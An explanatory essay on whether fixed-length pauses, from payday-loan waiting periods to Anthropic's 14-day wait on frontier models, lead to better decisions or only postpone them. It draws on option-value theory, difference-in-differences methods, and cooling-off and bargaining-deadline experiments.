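# Whether fixed-length pauses produce deliberation or only delay

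## What a fixed-length pause is and how to tell change from postponement

A fixed-length pause stops an activity until a set date, regardless of what anyone has achieved by then. Legislatures impose such pauses on gun sales, divorces and small loans. Governments have imposed them on whole fields of research, and since 2023 researchers and executives have proposed them for artificial intelligence. Supporters usually argue that people decide or prepare better when they have more time, while critics usually object that people just do later what they were already going to do. Both happen, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

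In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced an experimental 14-day wait. As Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), the wait begins whenever the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", meaning one that exceeds the highest capability yet reached. During the 14 days, Anthropic will not use the model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Suppose that on day 15 the model starts the same research it would otherwise have started on day 1. Whether anything but the date has changed depends on what people did during the two weeks and what would have happened without the wait.

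### Kinds of pause

Anthropic's rule is a waiting period, which is a set delay that runs separately for each act. Consumer law has many waiting periods. Florida, for example, makes anyone who has just repaid a payday loan (a small loan due on the borrower's next payday) wait 24 hours before taking out another. The lender stays open, and only that borrower has to wait.

A moratorium stops a whole activity for everyone it covers at the same time. For example, a town council might stop issuing building permits for six months while it rewrites its zoning code. Every builder faces the same start and end dates, so they all have the same reason to rush to get permits before the moratorium starts.

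A conditional pause ends when a stated condition is met, whatever the date. A restaurant that a health inspector shuts until it passes a second inspection may reopen in two days or never. A moratorium can end on a date or on a condition, and some pauses use both. Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model until at least January 2027 and, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

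Fixed-length and conditional pauses differ in practice in their exit rule, meaning what happens by default when the pause runs out and who can change that. A fixed-length pause ends by itself, so anyone who wants it to continue has to act, whereas under a conditional pause those who want to resume have to show that the condition has been met. With a fixed length, work may restart with nothing learned. A conditional pause may continue after the reason for it is gone, or the person judging the condition may have a stake in the answer.

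### What a pause is for

People impose pauses for different purposes, and a length that suits one may be useless for another. A night's sleep might be enough to let an impulse pass. A pause for gathering information works only if the information arrives before the pause ends, so one week is too short to wait for a test that takes three. When a pause is meant to give officials time to make rules, its proper length depends on how fast a council or parliament can write and pass them.

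A pause can also be meant simply to buy time. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued only for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

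When a pause is meant to buy time, postponement is the aim. If a city closes a bridge for a day to repair it, every lorry still crosses, a day late but on a sound bridge. The closure prevents no journeys, so judging it by the number prevented would make it look like a total failure. That number would be the same if the repair crew never turned up, and then the closure really would have been a waste. A pause meant to buy time should therefore be judged by the work people did during it.

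### What can happen to a paused act

A pause can change the decision, so that the act never happens or happens in a different form. It can also postpone the act, or people who see the pause coming can bring the act forward. Both are called displacement, meaning that the activity shifts in time but still happens. The act can also move to a place, person or method that the pause does not cover, which is called leakage. Most real pauses produce some mixture of these effects.

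Required waits between payday loans can postpone renewals while preventing very few of them. Burke, Lanning and colleagues (2014), in *CFPB Data Point*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, used lenders' records to compare three groups of states. Five states had no effective limit on rolling a loan over. Nine banned rollovers but let a borrower repay and borrow again on the same day. Four, including Florida, required a wait of at least a day. Same-day renewals were far less common in the states with a wait. But within 14 days of repayment, borrowers across the whole sample had renewed 82% of loans, and that share varied by only three percentage points between the groups. Measuring only same-day renewals would have made the waits look very effective.

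The likely reason is that a day's wait does nothing to fill the gap in the household budget, and for most of these borrowers, Burke and colleagues note, 14 days is less than the time to the next paycheck. Still, the comparison has weaknesses. It compares different states rather than following any state through a change in its law, so borrowers in the states with waits may have been keener to renew in the first place. In Alabama and Wisconsin, the wait applied only after two consecutive loans. The records also follow a customer within only one lender, so someone who repaid one lender and borrowed from another the same day would not be counted as renewing.

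### Counting displaced acts

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of dates can mislead. An activity runs at 100 acts a month. At the end of January, the government announces that it will ban the activity for all of March.

| Month | Acts without the pause | Acts with the pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| February (after the announcement) | 100 | 120 | +20 |
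| March (the pause) | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| April | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| May | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| June | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 590 | −10 |

The pause stopped 100 acts in March. But people squeezed in 20 extra acts beforehand and made up another 70 afterwards, so the pause prevented only 10. Displacement is the share of the stopped acts that turned up at some other time:

displacement = (extra acts before + extra acts after) / acts stopped = (20 + 70) / 100 = 90%

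A careless analyst could report several wrong figures from the same table, depending on which months they counted. March alone gives 100 acts prevented. Comparing March with February gives 120, which is more than would have taken place in March without the pause. Counting from March to the end of April gives 60, and counting to the end of May gives 30. Only a count that also includes February gives the true figure of 10. An analyst who counted only April and May would find 70 extra acts and might conclude that the pause had caused a sharp increase.

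The window therefore has to open before people hear about the pause and stay open until the catching up is over, or it will miss the displaced acts. But a long window also accumulates more random variation, which can hide the prevented acts. If the monthly count ordinarily varies by about 10 either way, a six-month total varies by roughly 24 (10 times the square root of six), and a true effect of 10 acts is too small to distinguish from that variation.

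Even a perfect count gives only a net figure. The 90 displaced acts may not all be by people whom the pause turned away, since some of those people may have given up while others who heard the news joined in. If the 10 missing acts took place across the border, the pause did not prevent them.

### Finding out what would have happened anyway

The table's weak point is its second column, the counterfactual, because nobody observes what would have happened without the pause. Small errors in that column can change the conclusion. Suppose interest in the activity was fading and the count would have been 95 a month from January to June. The expected total is then 570, and the same 590 acts mean the pause *added* 20.

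The standard way to estimate the missing column is difference-in-differences, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, describe as one of the most popular methods in the social sciences for estimating causes without an experiment. It needs a comparison group, such as a neighbouring county with no pause, and it compares changes over time:

effect = (paused place after − paused place before) − (comparison place after − comparison place before)

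Say both counties averaged 100 acts a month in the previous year. From January to June the county without a pause averages 95, a change of −5. The county with the pause averages 590/6, or about 98.3, a change of −1.7. The estimated effect is −1.7 − (−5), or about +3.3 acts a month, which comes to the 20 extra acts over six months. ("After" here covers the whole window, from January on, because a window that began in March would miss the rush.)

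This comparison assumes that the two places would have changed by the same amount without the pause, even if they started from different levels. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the two places moved together in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have little statistical power, so passing one does not prove the assumption.

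The method also requires a "before" figure that doesn't reflect any reaction to the policy, and with pauses it often does. People may act on the announcement, before the policy starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that economists tend to write this condition as if the concern were that the future might affect the past. In one of their examples, there is evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Piccininni and colleagues therefore treat the decision to adopt a policy and its start as separate events, each with its own effect. For a pause, the effect of the decision is generally the one that matters, because it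 includes the rush to act before the pause begins, so the "before" period has to end at the announcement.

A bump like the one in February is still hard to interpret. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) argues that a difference between the two groups before a policy starts may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both, and that the data alone cannot show how much comes from each. The paper proposes setting plausible limits on the size of each distortion and reporting the range of effects consistent with them. For a pause that everyone saw coming, the data probably support only a range, not a single number.

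Leakage causes a different problem because it contaminates the comparison group. If 30 acts a month move from the paused county to its neighbour, the paused county falls from 100 to 70 and the neighbour rises from 100 to 130. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of −60, although the total across the two counties is unchanged.

This counting helps little with an event that happens once, such as the arrival of an AI model with some new ability. For such an event, the measure is the retained delay, which is how much later the ability arrives because of the pause, after any catching up. This delay can be shorter than the pause if unused chips and ideas pile up in the meantime (an overhang).

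### Where a pause can fall in the making of an AI model

The effect of an AI pause also depends on which step of development it stops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes these steps. A developer first collects and cleans data. It then runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other material for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests. Engineers then add filters and tools to build a working system. The company can deploy this system internally for its own use or externally to customers, and it continues to update the system after release. The steps often overlap, and since early 2025 a growing share of the improvement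 has come from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work. A pause that covers only pretraining would not restrict either of these.

Outsiders can easily overlook internal deployment. OpenAI had its model GPT-4 available in-house for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Researchers differ somewhat on what the term covers. Some reserve it for systems that only the developer can use, while *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines it by the privileged tasks a model does inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data and testing other models. The second definition fits pauses better, because a model can be on sale to the public while it helps build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's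 model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A pause on release would not stop that work. Anthropic's 14-day wait instead keeps the new model out of capabilities research. But as Gould and Bostock observe in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), the research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

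## When waiting is worth its cost in theory

Delay can do harm even when it does no good. Customers go without a product, staff sit idle, and a patient may die waiting for a treatment that already exists. So anyone proposing a pause needs a reason to expect a better decision after it than before. Economists have worked out two such reasons, which are that new information may arrive in the meantime and that the people deciding may calm down.

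### Waiting for information

The argument about information comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land and when to preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In both cases only the choice to build is final, because builders can still clear a preserved forest next year, but nobody can restore an old forest once it has been cleared.

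Analysts usually handled such decisions by replacing each uncertain benefit with its average and picking the option with the highest total. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible acts too often, even for someone with no particular dislike of risk, because the averages leave out the chance to find something out first and choose afterwards. (Decades later, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted to having used the method too.) Arrow and Fisher's name for the value of that chance is quasi-option value:

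quasi-option value = E[max(value of acting, value of not acting)] − max(E[value of acting], E[value of not acting])

E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might be true, and max is the larger of the two values. The first term is what people get on average if they learn the truth before choosing. The second is what they get if they have to choose using only the averages. Whatever people lose by waiting is subtracted separately.

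The difference is never negative, because people who learn the truth can always ignore it. It is zero if the same choice would be best whatever they learned. As Fisher stresses, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

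A positive quasi-option value isn't a sufficient reason to wait either, since the losses from waiting may exceed the value of the information. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found that a critic had confused the two, and noted that Arrow and Fisher never advised against all irreversible acts. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example, a government that delays controls on greenhouse gases avoids spending money it can't recover on measures it may not need, but the planet warms in the meantime.

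Later economists asked whether the prospect of learning is still a reason to hold back when people can choose any amount of development rather than all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that this reason holds more widely than most had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can launch a project that nobody can undo. With probability 0.9 the project is safe and brings a gain of 10. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous and brings a loss of 50. Cancelling it is worth 0.

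launch now = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

A month's wait costs 1. If nobody learns anything during the month, the company launches anyway and ends up with 4 − 1 = 3. If the month reveals the truth, the company launches only a safe project:

wait and learn everything = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

The quasi-option value of knowing everything is 9 − 4 = 5, or five times the cost of the month.

Real tests miss things. Say a test catches a share d of dangerous projects and never raises a false alarm:

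wait and test = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 50 − 1 = 3 + 5d

Waiting beats launching now only if d is greater than 0.2. With a worse test, the company should launch at once, even though the launch is irreversible and might be a disaster. If the test also stops a share f of the safe projects, the value of waiting falls by 9f, so d has to exceed 0.2 + 1.8f. For example, a test that wrongly stops one safe project in ten must catch more than 38% of the dangerous ones to justify waiting.

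Information can also be too weak to change the decision. Launching is worthwhile until the probability of danger reaches one in six, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. Suppose a month of research raises the probability from 10% to 15%. The company is better informed, but launching is still worth 1 on average, so it goes ahead, and its staff's deliberation has only delayed the launch by a month.

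The same calculation applies to a perfect test that might not finish in time. If the test has probability d of finishing within the month, and the company otherwise launches without the result, the wait is again worth 3 + 5d.

A month's wait can be worthwhile without any learning if engineers use it to make the project safer. If they can repair a share r of the dangerous cases, waiting is worth 3 + 6r, because each repaired project avoids the loss of 50 and gains 10 instead. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) treat this as a separate reason to slow a technology down, and note that the argument is popular among the leading AI companies.

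Few people have measured quasi-option value, so it is hard to say how large it is outside invented examples. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which it justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value respondents put on being able to wait a year and learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

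### When people learn only by acting

All of this assumes that the information can arrive while the project is on hold. Fisher and Hanemann give the counterexample of an oil company that must drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. The company would learn nothing by waiting, so the need to learn becomes an argument for drilling. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental disputes were more like the forest, because the main doubts concern the damage, which scientists can investigate without starting the project. They also point out that even where people can learn only by acting, a small step may be enough. For example, the company may learn what it needs to know about the whole field from a few wells.

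People probably learn about a new technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a developer who learns in both ways, because some side effects appear only after a while. Scaling up can leave society stuck with a harmful technology, while waiting postpones the benefits.

Much of the disagreement about AI pauses depends on whether researchers can find dangerous tendencies by studying models that already exist. If they can, a pause on training larger models gives them time to look, and they lose little information by waiting. If those tendencies appear only in larger models, the pause also delays their discovery.

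### Waiting for a mood to pass

The argument so far assumes that people choose sensibly given what they know. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein has shown that they often don't. He distinguishes "hot" states, such as anger, fear, hunger or craving, from "cold" ones. In a hot state, people give enormous weight to whatever would relieve it and very little to preferences they have held for years. People in one state are also bad at predicting how they will act or feel in the other. A calm person underestimates what anger will make them do, and an angry person finds it hard to imagine being calm. A delay can help someone in a hot state even if they learn nothing new, so quasi-option value would not include this benefit.

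Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, with Loewenstein among them, argued for rules that do a lot for people who are making a mistake and cost everyone else very little. Cooling-off periods were one of their examples. A ban takes a choice away for good, whereas a wait gives it back a few days later. Let p be the share of people who are about to make a mistake, B the benefit of stopping one of them, and C the cost of the delay to each of the others. The wait is worthwhile if

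p × B > (1 − p) × C

If one buyer in 50 is about to make a mistake that would cost 500, and a mandatory delay prevents it but costs each of the other buyers 5, the rule saves an average of 10 per buyer and costs an average of 4.9. Its costs would exceed its benefits if a week's delay were dangerous for even a modest share of the other buyers.

Waiting periods give people time to back out before they act. Other cooling-off laws, as *Paternalism and Deliberation (2025)* notes, let consumers undo a purchase they have already made. Only waiting periods impose a pause, and experimenters have tested versions of them in the laboratory.

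Moods fade by themselves, which gives a cooling-off period a natural length. If a burst of anger halves every 12 hours, only a 64th of it remains after three days, and a fourth day would remove almost nothing more. A legislature can therefore set one length for everybody without knowing what each person is deciding. The length is only rough, because grief lasts longer than rage, but it doesn't depend on anyone solving a problem. Waiting doesn't relieve pressure in this way when the pressure isn't a mood. The payday borrowers who waited a day and then renewed their loans still had the same shortfall in their household budgets.

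Information doesn't arrive on a fixed schedule. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how long to hold back an AI far more capable than people, assuming that safety research gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best delay ranges from nothing to many years, depending on the starting risk and the speed of the research. A short wait is best if research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because extra time reduces the risk too little. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, which makes delay look worse than it would to someone who also counts future generations. But under other values, the best delay would still depend on the speed of research, which is unknown.

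### Ending on a date or on a condition

A calendar date suits a cooling-off period. If the purpose of a pause is to learn something, it seems more natural to resume once the answer is known, though nobody knows when that will be.

In the earlier example, suppose each month of waiting costs 1 and a perfect test has either a one in two chance (a quick test) or a one in ten chance (a slow one) of producing a result in any given month. Nobody knows which kind of test it is. Under the rules with a time limit, the company launches without a result if none has arrived by the limit.

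| Rule | Quick test | Slow test | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait exactly one month | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait until the test reports | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Wait until the test reports, but at most two months | 6.25 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

Waiting for the test result is the best rule if the test is quick and easily the worst if it is slow. An average wait of ten months costs 10, while a project launched only when it is safe brings in 9 on average. The one-month pause gives up some of the gain from waiting but avoids most of the loss. The best rule here is to wait for the result up to a time limit, although its advantage over the one-month pause is small and would disappear if people spent long arguing about whether the test had really produced a result.

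People may well dispute whether a condition for ending a pause has been met. A developer can pick an easy test and declare it passed, and an opponent who never wanted the project can keep finding the evidence insufficient. A fixed date leaves much less to dispute. It limits indefinite obstruction and commits people to resuming, although announcing it in advance also gives them a reason to stockpile. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares what a regulator would have to check under different rules for AI companies. For one kind of pause, the regulator must check that no chips are training or improving models. To enforce a ceiling on risk, which works much like a condition, it needs outside assessors to estimate the risk itself. Gan also identifies the basic trade-off between fixing the danger with a ceiling, which lets the delay vary, and fixing the dates, which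 lets the danger vary.

How firmly an end date binds anyone depends on the exit rule. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, observes that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default. A temporary law lapses unless legislators renew it, while a permanent one continues unless they repeal it. In practice the difference is large, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one, and supporters of an expiring moratorium have to assemble a majority again to extend it. The US Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, its main anti-terrorism law after September 11.

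Gersen's case for expiry dates resembles the argument from quasi-option value. Lawmakers who have to decide again later will know at least as much as they did the first time, so they are more likely to get it right, particularly if the first decision was a guess. Alexander Hamilton used a similar argument in the *Federalist Papers* to defend the two-year limit on military funding, which would make legislators reconsider the army at least that often. But Gersen notes that legislators may give a temporary law little thought precisely because it is temporary, in which case the extra information hardly matters.

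The record gives some grounds for that worry. In the 1970s many American states put expiry dates on their regulatory agencies to make legislators review them. The idea soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, judged that they had removed only trivial regulations. Kysar (2011) went further and denied that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied that Kysar's argument was convincing for tax law but that Kysar had applied it too broadly. Even on this more favourable view, an expiry date guarantees only an occasion to decide again, not that anyone will think the decision through.

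Milestones would tie the second decision more closely to what people have learned. Start-up investors use them, paying out money in stages and keeping the right to walk away. Gersen suspects that legislators would find it harder to specify milestones in advance.

Koh and Sanguanmoo make the strongest theoretical case against a rigid date. They look for rules that protect society as well as possible in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know what a company will learn or how little it cares about harm to others. One such rule caps how far the technology may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as information comes in. It is the only one of these rules that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. With a fixed date, the regulator will want to break its promise if alarming evidence turns up the day before the pause ends. However, the regulator in the model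 can revise the cap as soon as it learns something, which a legislature can't do if it needs a new majority for every change.

### Companies and legislatures

Organisations have the same reason as individuals to wait for information, and companies do so voluntarily. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delaying it would cost more than the information it expects to gain is worth. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)* applies this kind of reasoning to companies adopting AI. Expecting the technology to improve quickly can be a reason to hold off installing today's version throughout the business.

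The usual reason given for making a company wait is that it doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose that in the earlier example the company would suffer only 5 of the loss of 50, and other people the rest. Launching now is worth 8.5 to the company, and waiting a month for perfect information is worth 8, so it launches. For society as a whole, launching now is still worth 4 and waiting 8. The company is neither making an error nor in a hot state. Waiting would be even less attractive to it if a competitor might take its customers during the month.

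A compulsory wait solves only part of this problem, because someone has to act on what is learned during the month. *Robust Technology Regulation (2024)* points out that private laboratories are often best placed to learn about a technology's harms, but have little incentive to report them truthfully to a regulator who wants less development than they do. If the company would profit even from the dangerous version, it will launch despite a bad result. Unless the regulator can also see the result and stop the launch, the rule only delays it.

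The cooling-off argument applies less well to training large AI models. By the time a company starts training one, its managers have spent months arranging the money and chips, so any impulse has had time to fade. The pressure to hurry from competition and investors will be just as strong two weeks later. Any justification for Anthropic's 14-day wait must therefore come from what staff can learn or fix in that time.

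Legislatures are more excitable. Gersen describes how a newly recognised risk can frighten the public and put politicians under intense pressure to act on poor information. Gersen found little evidence either way on whether the laws they then pass are worse than others, and the public may have worried too little before. But in such a case the moratorium itself could be the hasty act. An expiry date lets the legislature respond at once and decide again after the fright has passed, so here the cooling-off argument supports an end date on the pause more than the pause itself.

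## Experiments that make people wait before deciding

If moods fade and thinking takes time, people who have to wait should choose differently from people who don't. Experimenters can test this by choosing at random who waits and using the others' decisions to estimate what would have happened without the wait. Most of these experiments impose waits of ten minutes to two days. The sums of money at stake are small, and nearly all participants decide alone.

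### Time to think or a later reward

A delay can make people more patient without giving them time to think. *When waiting to choose increases patience* (Dai and Fishbach, 2013) shows this with an online lottery. One group chose between $50 in three days and $55 in 23 days, and another between $50 in 30 days and $55 in 50 days. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, 31% of the first group and 56% of the second chose the larger prize. The larger prize came 20 days after the smaller one in both cases, but 20 days seem shorter when both prizes are far off.

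Other participants had to wait about a month before choosing, and they also became more patient. But besides thinking, people can spend a month talking to friends, learning something relevant or getting used to waiting. To explain the effect, Fishbach proposes that people infer from waiting that they must value the prize.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) cut the wait to an hour and designed their experiment to separate these explanations. They hired 122 people online to count the zeros in grids of 150 digits. Each grid took about a minute. Each person divided the work between two periods. Doing it all in the first period meant 40 grids, while putting it all off until the second could mean up to 60, depending on how fast postponed work grew. Finishing early didn't end the session sooner, so the main reward for working early was having less to do overall.

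| Group | Learned the options | Chose | Worked | Average grids done early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | At the start | At the start | Hours 1 and 2 | 30.4 |
| Wait | At the start | After an hour | Hours 2 and 3 | 35.4 |
| Choice made ahead | At the start | At the start | Hours 2 and 3 | 31.6 |
| Uninformed wait | After an hour | After an hour | Hours 2 and 3 | 29.1 |

The people who chose ahead had no more time to think than those with no wait, but they started work an hour later. They did only about one more grid early, a difference that could easily be chance, so postponing the work did little by itself. People who knew the options and then waited an hour did five more grids early, an increase of 17%. People who waited an hour without knowing the options did no better than those who hadn't waited.

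The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison between waiting and not waiting with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation, and found an increase of 14%. They also asked these participants trick questions that are easier to get right on second thought. People who had waited scored no better, which suggests that they had used the hour to think about their particular choice rather than becoming more thoughtful in general.

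The third experiment took place in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each of 258 customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, and the coupon gained another bag for every day they kept it, up to five. Some could use it at once, while for the others the whole schedule started a day later. Of the first group, 25% took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait. Imas and colleagues caution that the first group was already in the shop, while the second had to come back whatever they chose. Some customers may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later.

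Among customers who passed up the single bag, however, those in the waiting group cashed in 0.73 days sooner than those in the group with no wait, mostly for four bags. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, because the least patient people in the group with no wait had already cashed in. But selection can't explain the average across all customers. Even if all the patient customers in the group with no wait had waited for five bags, that group would have averaged 4.00 bags and the waiting group 3.98, given the 0.73-day gap. If they had settled for fewer, the waiting group would have been further behind. The wait therefore prevented some very hasty choices without getting people more flour on average. This may be because many customers had a particular day in mind, since the waiting group reached four bags on the same day as the others reached five.

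### Advance notice of a discount

In *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020) tested a waiting period in ordinary shopping. They used a phone app to offer low-income Americans 30% off fruit and vegetables on up to four trips. Some shoppers learned of the discount in the shop and others 4 to 48 hours earlier. Some could choose a discount on baked goods instead. The data cover 805 shoppers, including a group with no discount who spent an average of $4.03 a trip on fruit and vegetables. The discount alone raised this by about $5.11, and the wait added another $1.46.

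The evidence for the wait alone is weaker than the paper's most striking figure suggests. Compared with the group that got no discount, the increase was 61% larger when shoppers both waited and chose their discount beforehand than when they got the ordinary discount. When shoppers had no choice of discount, the wait added $1.14, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

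Advance notice also lets people plan. Someone who hears about a discount the day before can write a shopping list, or put off buying vegetables until the discounted trip. The experimenters saw only the trips that shoppers reported, so they couldn't check whether people had shifted purchases from other trips. Brownback and colleagues argue that such shifts don't affect their comparison because everyone with a discount had the same incentive to save purchases for the discounted trips. But shoppers with notice were better able to do so, at least the first time. The differences between the treatments were clearest on the first two trips, so the effect may fade as people get used to the routine.

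### Cooling off after an unfair offer

Counting zeros and buying vegetables don't make people angry, so these experiments don't test whether a delay helps someone in a "hot" state. Economists often test that with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the division or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people reject low offers, and those who do tend to report more anger. If the anger passes during a delay, people should reject fewer low offers.

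The results conflict. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg, in *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game* (2001), found that an hour's wait made no difference. Grimm and Mengel, in *Let me sleep on it* (2010), studied 168 students in Maastricht and found a very large effect after a wait of about ten minutes, which the students spent filling in a questionnaire. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (2008), ran an internet experiment with 1,250 people, mostly German students, and let responders reconsider after 24 hours. They paid some people in cash and others in lottery tickets for 500-euro prizes, with each ticket worth one euro on average.

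| Experiment | Offer out of 10 | Wait | Rejected without the wait | Rejected with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel | 1 | About 10 minutes | 100% | 34% |
| Grimm and Mengel | 2 | About 10 minutes | 84% | 25% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash | 2 | 24 hours | 43% | 39% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, lottery tickets | 2 | 24 hours | 28% | 21% |

The length of the wait doesn't explain the pattern, since ten minutes had a far larger effect than a day. Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when the stakes seem high, because rejections fell significantly only among people playing for lottery tickets. But this conclusion rests on very few people. With lottery tickets, 11 responders switched from rejecting to accepting and three switched the other way, compared with nine and six with cash. Based on those counts, rejections fell about 4 percentage points more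 with lottery tickets than with cash, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference could easily be chance. Grimm and Mengel also paid ordinary cash, yet found the largest effect of all.

There is also little sign that what people do while they wait matters. Grimm and Mengel used three questionnaires, one with neutral questions such as people's favourite colour, one with puzzles and one about social justice. Acceptance rates didn't differ significantly between them, but with about 14 responders per questionnaire, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. In the internet experiment people spent the day as they liked, and only one of those who changed their minds had discussed the game with anyone.

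A more promising explanation is that the delay came at different points in the two experiments. Grimm and Mengel's responders saw the offer, waited and then gave their only answer. Those in the internet experiment had already answered when they learned that they could reconsider. Many people dislike reversing themselves, and Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden part of the effect. If it did, a wait before people answer should have a larger effect than a chance to revise their answer afterwards. This remains a guess, because no experiment here varied only the timing of the delay.

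Grimm and Mengel had only 42 responders with the delay and 42 without, and their main result is based only on those who received low offers, so its size may be partly luck. In the internet experiment, everyone got a second chance after a day and nobody got one immediately, so it can't separate the effect of the day from the effect of being asked again.

It is also debatable whether accepting a low offer is the better decision. Most of those who switched in the lottery version gave a reason like "two lottery tickets are better than none", which sounds sensible. But someone who gives up two euros to punish a greedy proposer may be acting on a principle they would still endorse a week later. When a delay changes an answer, we can't tell from the experiment which answer was right. The better choice is clearer in the grid-counting experiment, since few people would defend counting zeros for longer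 than necessary.

### Agreements that must meet a deadline

Some pauses are meant to give opposing sides time to agree on a rule, so a fixed end date becomes a bargaining deadline. In a series of experiments, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements cluster just before time runs out. This *deadline effect* persisted much more consistently than other features of the bargaining when they changed the conditions. It also occurs outside the laboratory. In a sample of court cases that Williams (1983) described, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

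Negotiators may delay for strategic reasons, not only out of laziness. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) models negotiations in which a few people never lower their demands and everyone else gains by pretending to be one of them. Conceding early would reveal the pretence, so ordinary bargainers hold out and risk running out of time. Making failure more painful can produce more agreements, but in some models a larger share of them then comes at the last moment.

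Suppose a government halts an industry for six months so that companies and their critics can negotiate safety rules. If the deadline effect applies, five months might pass with almost no visible concessions even if the talks will eventually succeed. Extending the halt to nine months could just move the serious bargaining from the sixth month to the ninth. If the parties expect an extension, they have little reason to concede in the sixth month.

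Very short deadlines also do harm. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* describes an experiment in which some pairs had ten minutes to divide a sum and others had far less, in one version only 90 seconds. First proposals and concessions were much the same, but pairs under more time pressure more often failed to agree and were less likely to settle on an equal split. Failures rose most among pairs whose first proposals conflicted most. Extra time can also help when the parties have different information. *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) presents a theory in which costly delay can bring out information that improves the final decision.

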